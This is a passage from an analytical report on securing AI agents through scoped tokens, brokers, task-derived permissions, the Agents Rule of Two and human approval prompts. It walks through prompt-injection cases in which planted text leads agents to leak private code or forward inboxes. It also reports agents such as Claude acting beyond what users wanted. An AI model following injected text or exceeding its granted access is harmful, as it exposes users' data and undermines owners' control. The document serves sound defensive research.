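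Authorisation is optional in MCP, and many server operators leave it out. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% offered their tools without authentication. The researchers in that study tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

### How much does an agent's reach shrink?

Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program that stands between agents and their tools and checks every call. For each delegation, the broker issues a new short-lived token, narrowed to the task and bound to the agent that receives it. It borrows from macaroons, a 2014 token design that uses a chain of keyed hashes to stop anyone from widening a token:

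s₀ = H(*k*, token's number)

s₁ = H(s₀, first restriction)

s₂ = H(s₁, second restriction)

Here *k* is the issuer's secret key, and the agent holds only the latest value, such as s₂. Anyone who has s₂ can add a third restriction by computing s₃. To remove the second restriction, they would need s₁, and they can't work backwards from s₂ to get it. The issuer knows *k*, so it can recompute the whole chain and check the result. (In the broker's version, agents don't add restrictions themselves but ask the broker for a narrower token.)

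The researchers tested the broker in 2,000 random scenarios. Each had a compromised sub-agent in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. When all the agents shared one bearer token, the sub-agent could carry out all 8,100 actions in every scenario. With the broker's tokens, it could carry out an average of 1.5.

Both figures follow almost directly from the set-up. The shared token was designed to permit everything, which makes it broader than many real credentials, and the broker permitted only the sub-agent's task. In an environment with ten times as many actions, the same broker would have looked ten times better. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that the size of the reduction depends on the environment. They argue that the important result is that a narrowed token's reach depends on the task, while a shared token's reach grows with every system the company adds.

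The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of identity from the effect of permissions. The whole reduction came from the narrower scope, since a plain bearer token limited to the same 1.5 actions would have confined the sub-agent just as well. Binding the token to the sub-agent while leaving it valid for all 8,100 actions wouldn't have confined it at all, because binding matters only if somebody takes the token elsewhere. So an owner who gives ten agents separate identities but copies the old permissions to each one hasn't reduced what any of them can do.

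The broker also resisted 11 direct attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. Nobody should be able to guess a sound signature in 200,000 tries, so the forgery result is unsurprising, though such a test can expose programming mistakes. Each permission check took about 2.6 millionths of a second on a laptop, which is very little compared with running a model. The main burden on a company would be operating the broker and registering every agent.

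The tests didn't use a language model, and the researchers haven't yet connected the broker to the frameworks they examined. The researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they haven't released the broker's code. The experiment shows that the design can work, but it doesn't measure how much damage the design would prevent in a real company.

### What identity leaves unsolved

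A valid identity doesn't prove that an agent is behaving well, because a prompt injection can still make it do harm that its token permits. Dantuluri and Sundi report that their broker blocks confused deputies. But the broker only compares each request with the token, so it can block this misuse only when the agent requests something outside its task.

A compromised runtime is harder to deal with. Attestation confirms that the right program is running in the right place, which may still be true after an intruder gets in. The Codex flaw let an outsider run commands inside the agent's own container. That intruder might not need to copy a private key, because they could have the agent's software sign requests for them. Dantuluri and Sundi confirmed this limit in their own test, where a stolen token worked once the attacker could also present the agent's identity. Keeping the key in special hardware,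 as Kasselman and colleagues suggest, makes it harder to copy but doesn't by itself stop an intruder from using it in place.

Even so, an intruder who can't take the key out of the container has to stay inside it, and loses access when the owner shuts it down. By contrast, the thieves in the Drift breach could use Drift's tokens from their own machines. As a further precaution, Bu (2026) proposed, in a message to an internet standards mailing list, separating the part of the agent that plans from the part that uses credentials. GitHub's Agentic Workflows already do something similar by having a separate job make the agent's changes.

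Agents on employees' own computers often have no identity separate from the employee's. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that an agent running under a person's local account can impersonate that person and use all of their access. Giving the agent its own certificate changes little if it can also open the files where the employee keeps passwords.

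Delegation between companies raises a different problem, because each company runs its own authorisation server. If Maria's agent asks a travel agency's agent to book a flight, and that agent calls an airline, the airline has to decide whether to trust a token that began with Maria's employer. In the draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that the existing standard can list earlier agents but has no common rules for preserving and checking that list over several exchanges. They propose six ways of doing so, which differ in how much of the chain each party can see. A travel agency, for example, might not want an airline to know who employs its customers. In another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) notes that different kinds of token have no consistent way to describe an agent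 acting for someone in another organisation.

### Do agents need a new kind of identity?

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) argue in *AI Identity* that identity systems designed for people can't simply be extended to agents. A person has a body, a continuous memory and legal standing, while an agent may have no memory between sessions. Anyone with an agent's model and settings can run a thousand copies of it, and a changed instruction can alter its behaviour without altering its name. The same input can also produce different actions, so knowing what an agent is doesn't reveal what it will do. Otsuka and colleagues want an agent's identity to cover whether what it does continues to match what its owner declares it to be.

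Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, object that a token's contents are fixed once a server issues it, while an agent's circumstances change as it works. They propose treating delegation as a set of conditions that the system checks at each request, such as whether the agent is still inside the company's network. An agent would have its own identity but could act only under a person's delegation.

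By contrast, Kasselman and colleagues' draft treats an agent as an ordinary workload that calls a language model. They argue that many new proposals reinvent existing standards, and they call static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity. Some of them write in IDPro's *Assembly Required*: "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, takes the same view of MCP, whose July revision applied established OAuth practices rather than introducing a new identity model. Several people in Kasselman's group work for companies that sell identity or cloud services built on existing standards, so they have a commercial reason to prefer those standards, but also long experience of running them.

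Companies already give identities to software, which weakens Otsuka and colleagues' comparison with people. An ordinary web server also has no body, and a company may run a thousand copies of it. SPIFFE was designed for programs like this. Agents are less predictable than a web server, but a new kind of identity wouldn't change that. Otsuka and colleagues' proposal to compare an agent's declared and actual behaviour is closer to monitoring than to identity, and detectors of hijacked agents still produce many false alarms.

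Long chains of delegation are the better argument for something new, and on these the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kasselman and colleagues say their framework should help identify where existing standards need extending, and the drafts on chains are extensions of this kind. Likewise, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found that people who sent comments on agent security to the US government widely thought established security principles still apply but need adapting. According to the Technology Policy Institute (2026), commenters who wrote about identity, including Okta and Cloudflare, wanted unique credentials for each agent and regarded NIST's existing identity guidelines as a sound but incomplete foundation.

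The breaches so far mostly support the case for existing methods. The attackers who hit Drift, Composio and Cline's publishing system all used stolen tokens, which could have been less useful to them if the tokens had carried fewer permissions, expired sooner and worked only for their rightful holder. In the GitHub leak that Noma demonstrated, the agent used access its owner had given it, so a new kind of identity wouldn't have helped. The argument's weakness is that many companies don't apply the existing methods, and a method can't protect companies that find it too much trouble to adopt. Security engineers have warned against shared and long-lived keys for decades, yet many organisations still share accounts between agents.

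### What companies can use now

The most widely supported new option is an MCP extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. In June, Carleton (*Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, 2026) announced that it was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta were adopting it. The extension lets a company's identity provider, the system that handles employees' logins, decide which connections to allow, so each employee no longer has to connect an assistant to each service and approve a consent screen every time. When an employee signs in, the identity provider issues a signed statement about them, which the service's authorisation server exchanges for its own access token (InfoQ, 2026).

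An administrator could use this extension to prevent a case like Vercel's, where an employee gave an outside product's agents "Allow All" access to a work account. But employees inherit access to every server that the organisation has approved for them. Atlassian, which offers the extension in a private beta, says its server can already be connected when a user signs in. An employee's assistant may therefore be able to reach a project tracker that the employee would never have connected. The administrator approves a product such as Claude, so several agents working inside that product may still share one identity.

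According to Model Context Protocol documentation, cancelling an employee's access at the identity provider takes effect immediately in all connected software. That should be true of new tokens, but Atlassian's server issues its own access tokens, and one it has already issued could keep working until it expires unless Atlassian also checks for cancellations.

The extension covers a company's employees and the outside services they use, but longer chains between companies are at an earlier stage. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a common login standard, included the extension in a test of whether different vendors' products work together. The foundation invited vendors to show at a conference in Las Vegas that an agent's identity and permissions still hold when the agent crosses into another organisation.

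Products that support SPIFFE are already available for agents that run on a company's own servers. Otsuka and colleagues mention HashiCorp's Vault, widely used software for storing secrets, which now accepts SPIFFE identities directly. Of the ten standards they evaluated, they rate only workload identity as production-ready, but they note that it covers authentication and not permissions. By September, a working group at the IETF, which publishes many of the internet's standards, had also adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft. The group will develop the draft further, but it is not a finished standard.

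NIST has moved more slowly. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show companies how to apply existing standards to agents. It would cover how to identify agents, authorise them, link them to the people they act for, log their actions and track where their data came from. The project would produce a practice guide with example systems that NIST builds in its laboratories from commercial products.

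The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session in November, Galluzzo (2026) still described the project as planned. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre, lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". (SI stands for Super Intelligence, which the page now uses in place of AI.) The centre has published a summary of the comments and a collection of resources, but not yet a project description or a practice guide.

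The first phase will also exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, because a company has more control over its own agents. According to NIST's post, a business dealing with consumers' agents may not be able to tell an agent from a person, particularly if the person has given the agent their password. The gym whose waiting list Andrew's assistant changed was probably in this position, since the assistant was using his account.

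## Can an agent's permissions be narrowed without making it useless?

Giving an agent its own identity helps its owner see what it does and stop it, but doesn't reduce what it can do. The owner has to remove permissions to do that, and an agent with too few permissions can't finish its work. The owner usually has to choose the permissions before anyone knows exactly which ones a task will need.

### How much access should an agent have?

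The most cautious advice, from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, is never to grant agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

Limiting an agent to work that can't cause much harm keeps the owner's loss small even when other defences fail. Models still follow some injected instructions, thieves still steal tokens, and a hijacked agent's logs can look normal. The limit also reduces the damage from attacks that nobody has thought of yet. An owner who relies on a sophisticated permission system instead depends on it having no gaps.

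The opposing view is that a useful agent needs access that changes with the task. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported attack in which a malicious instruction in a public GitHub repository led an agent to publish its user's private code. A token that could only read that one repository would have prevented the attack, but it wouldn't let the agent fix a failing build, which might be the user's next request.

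An agent's access may also need to shrink when conditions change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that a company has approved under certain assumptions about the market. If a severe disruption breaks those assumptions, the company should lower the agent's limits or require approval for its trades, even though the agent hasn't changed. A fixed grant would leave it with full authority during the disruption. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan) makes a related point about credentials that an agent holds permanently but needs only for some tasks. If the agent held them only during those tasks, an attacker who compromised it at another time couldn't misuse them.

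The two sides disagree less than they seem to. An appendix to the agencies' guidance recommends fitting privileges to each sub-task and revoking any extra rights as soon as the sub-task is finished. The guidance also explains how to control high-impact actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to use agents for more than low-risk work. The two sides still disagree about whether good controls make it acceptable to give an agent sensitive work now, and the answer depends on how well the controls perform.

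### Fixed narrow scopes

The simplest control is a credential that covers one job. The service enforces the credential's limits, so nothing the model reads can widen them. Such a credential suits an agent that only summarises the issues in one repository.

Narrow credentials suit a general assistant much less well, because each new kind of task fails until someone issues another credential. An owner who gets tired of this may grant every permission at once. Dividing the work among several narrow agents avoids a single broad credential, but *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) warns that permissions spread over several agents may combine. If one agent can read private files and passes its results to another that can post publicly, the two can leak something that neither could leak alone.

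Many developers may not yet restrict what their agents can access. In interviews for *The Perils of Agency* (2026), 9 of 35 developers described controls on which data and tools their agents could use, though some of the others may have had such controls without mentioning them.

### Permissions derived from the task

Software can instead work out a new set of permissions for each request. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that does this with rules about which tools an agent may call and with which arguments. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

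1. A language model turns the request into rules. At first, the agent may only search for Alice's email.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages, posted to the workplace chat service Slack. The model proposes new rules that let the agent read messages and post to Slack.
3. A solver, a program that tests logical formulas, compares the new rules with the old ones. The new rules allow calls that the old ones didn't, so the change needs approval.
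4. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model limits posts to that name. This only removes permissions, so Progent applies it automatically.
5. One of the messages contains a prompt injection that tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

Even if the injection also misleads the model that writes the rules, the solver will still classify the proposed change as an expansion of permissions, and someone can refuse it.

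Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted text can divert agents from banking, travel and office tasks. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. With other models running the agent, task success held steady or fell slightly.

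These tests approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. Shi and colleagues also tried other settings. Freezing the initial rules stopped many attacks, but letting them change improved both security and task success, even when every expansion was approved. Refusing all expansions gave the best security of the automatic settings. Human review cut successful attacks to zero, but the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to just anyone. Only 6% of the rule changes needed approval, so a reviewer would have had few decisions to make.

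The AgentDojo figures exclude two attacks in which planted text persuades the agent to book a different, legitimate hotel. Shi and colleagues consider these unrealistic as injections, because someone who controls the hotel information could change it and mislead a person too. That is a fair reason to exclude them, but it leaves the problem of the $120 shoes unsolved, since permission to book a hotel doesn't determine which hotel is best. The agents also kept access to non-sensitive, read-only tools in every AgentDojo task, so the test is better evidence about blocking harmful actions than about limiting what an agent can read.

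A model that writes permissions can grant too few or too many. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and also granted unused or sensitive ones. Making such a model stricter would reduce the unnecessary permissions but probably cause it to leave out more necessary ones. The system in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) sets a limit for the whole task before a coding agent reads any repository text or tool output. This at least keeps attackers from influencing the limit, but the agent may discover only by reading the code that it needs something outside it.

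Permissions can also match a plan perfectly when the plan itself is too intrusive. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways to prepare a report. One processes approved records locally, and the other retrieves a larger dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the second plan may be necessary for that plan, but the task doesn't need any of the extra access. They propose that the agent look for a plan π that is good enough and satisfies

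*A*(π) ⊆ *G*

where *A*(π) is the set of permissions the plan needs and *G* is what the user has already granted. Only if no such plan exists should the agent ask for more. Sometimes there is no clear winner, for instance if one plan reads sensitive files and the other sends milder data to an outside company. Someone then has to decide which risk is worse.

### What does narrowing cost?

Three other systems narrow permissions in different ways. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) first works out what an agent's tools actually do from their code and usage records, then restricts which tools are available at each step. *MiniScope* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) arranges permissions in a hierarchy and asks the user about them much as a phone does. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* presents BlastGuard, which builds permissions from the user's request, tracks untrusted text and tries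 out risky calls before allowing them.

| System | Attacks or excess access | Ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Progent on AgentDojo | Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Task success about the same |
| Progent on ASB | Attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9% | Task success about the same |
| AgenTRIM on AgentDojo | Attack success fell substantially | Task performance stayed high |
| BlastGuard, 80 scenarios | Less unauthorised damage | Kept 87.5% of task success |
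| MiniScope | Fewer permissions than a method that relied on a language model | Calls took 1% to 6% longer |

BlastGuard loses about one task in eight, the most in the table, and an owner might well switch off a system that failed that often. But the researchers tested these systems on different tasks, so the table can't be used to rank them.

Attack success rates also don't measure how much damage each attack does. In the BlastGuard pilot, attacks succeeded 20% of the time against each of two agents, but one agent's damage score was 89 times the other's. Progent's remaining 1% attack success rate might therefore matter little for an agent that can only send chat messages but a great deal for one that can pay invoices.

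### An intermediary that holds the credential

An owner can also keep the credential away from the agent. The agent sends a request to an intermediary, which checks it and makes the call itself. Zhou and Zhang describe two such systems. MiniScope passes on requests that fall within the current session's permissions. In SUDP, the user approves a standard description of one operation, and a custodian that holds the credential carries out an operation only if it matches that description.

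Having an intermediary hold the keys protects well against theft, because an agent can't reveal a key it has never had. It doesn't prevent confused deputy attacks, in which an attacker tricks the agent into misusing its access, because the intermediary will carry out a harmful request if its rules allow it.

Its rules may also be looser than what the user agreed to. In one of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice, but the system turns this into a credential for sending mail in general. The mail service can check that credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob. To prevent this, the intermediary or the service has to enforce the recipient and the content as well, so that:

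effects the controls allow ⊆ effects the user approved

A system can check each request correctly and still allow the wrong result. If a user wants one item and the agent gives the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one, they may buy two. A single agent can also buy twice by retrying a purchase that seemed to fail but went through. Zhou and Zhang suggest that the system reserve the item before either agent buys it and give every attempt at the same purchase the same identifier.

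The intermediary also has to handle every route the agent can use. Progent can run as a separate proxy without changing the agent, but then it can't check built-in tools that bypass it. An intermediary that holds many customers' credentials is also an attractive target, as the Composio breach showed.

### Asking a person

Many agents ask their users before doing anything risky. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an automated replacement for these permission prompts, reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of them. It also warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

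Anthropic also tested how often people notice a dangerous request. It had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. The testers weren't working on their own code, which may have made them less careful, although they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic had an interest in a favourable comparison, since it published the results when it made the automated check the default, but the gap is very large.

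Users also turn off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. An owner who narrows an agent's permissions and relies on prompts for everything else may therefore have no effective limit.

The automated check also makes mistakes. In an earlier test, Anthropic gave it 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, which would be about two in a job of 500 actions. Claude usually finds another way after a mistaken block. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure, and Rehberger's successful attacks on the same mode are a good reason to follow it.

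People may make better decisions when they are asked to make fewer, more important ones. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those plans were probably poor rather than dangerous, but users were clearly reading them. The six agencies recommend human approval for high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, and want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions those are.

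### Three properties that shouldn't meet

Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. A rule known as the Agents Rule of Two forbids an agent from having all three of these properties in one session:

- It reads untrusted input, such as public bug reports.
- It can see sensitive data.
- It can send information out or change something.

The reasoning is that data theft by prompt injection needs all three properties. Without untrusted input, a stranger can't give the agent instructions. Without sensitive data, there is nothing secret to steal. Without the ability to make changes or send data out, the agent can't pass the secret on. The rule resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta" but also covers changes that send nothing out. It would have stopped the leak that Noma demonstrated on GitHub.

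Withdrawing a permission isn't enough to satisfy the rule, because what the agent read may still be in its context. Parkinson and colleagues therefore make the properties "sticky". Once an agent has had access to private data, the session counts as sensitive until the system clears the whole context.

The rule makes some legitimate work harder. A developer who wants an agent to move private code into a public repository, after reading public comments about it, needs an exception from the owner or a separate process that removes anything sensitive. The rule also permits some harmful combinations. An agent that reads public issues and can change public code has only two of the properties, but an injection could still make it add a back door. Harm can also occur without malicious input, as when Andrew's gym assistant cancelled a stranger's booking.

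### Making extra access cost more

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege, which combines several of these ideas. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more, up to a maximum its owner sets. Borrowed permissions expire automatically, and stronger ones expire sooner. In their example, permission to read lasts up to 60 minutes and permission to write up to 20. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills over time.

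The price depends partly on how close the session is to breaking the rule on combined properties. If φ is the share of the three properties already present, counting any that the new permission would add, the system multiplies the basic price by

*s* = 1 ÷ (1 − φ)

| Properties present | φ | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| Two | 2/3 | 3 |
| Three | 1 | None; the system refuses the request |

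With all three, the formula would divide by zero, which corresponds to an infinite price. The system refuses the request before calculating a price, whatever the budget.

Suppose an agent that has read public issues now has to fix a build in a public repository. It already has one property, untrusted input, which multiplies the price by 1.5. Reading the code has a basic price of 1 unit a minute, so it costs 1.5. Writing has a basic price of 3 and adds a second property, the power to change something, which raises the multiplier to 3. Reading and writing together therefore cost (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. An agent that can see these prices has a reason to diagnose the fault first and ask for write access only when it is ready to make the change. In Parkinson and colleagues' simulation, an agent that did this spent 93 units, while borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start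 would have cost 240.

They also simulated a prompt injection that told an agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent obtained read access to eight private repositories before its remaining budget was too small for another. The system refused its attempt to publish the code because that would have added the third property. The budget limited how much the agent could read, but the fixed rule prevented the leak. The multiplier adds no guarantee of its own, and a misled agent may ignore how much of the budget each permission uses.

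This proposal is untested. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers in the simulation to illustrate the idea, and they describe how well it would work in practice as an open question. The proposal's guarantees depend on labelling every tool correctly and on the system controlling every credential the agent can reach, so an agent could get around it with a password left in a forgotten file.

A companion study by Parkinson and colleagues tested a simpler version that added a fixed privilege cost from 1 to 10 to each tool's description, with no multiplier, budget or enforcement. It reran the scenarios in which modest tools fail at first, with no attacker involved. The labels halved the rate at which the model Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool too early, from 38.4% to 19.1%. Most of the improvement was only a delay, because the model tried each modest tool once and then used a powerful one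 anyway. The share of tasks it completed without any powerful tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%.

Adding an instruction to prefer low-privilege tools and retry them raised that share to 51.1%, while the share of tasks completed by any means fell from 96.0% to 90.4%. The effect on usefulness varied widely between models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, which often gave up after the first errors, the instruction alone raised completion from 19.9% to 32.0%. For the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the cost labels alone cut completion from 82.0% to 45.2%, largely because it called nonexistent tools in 296 scenarios, up from 96.
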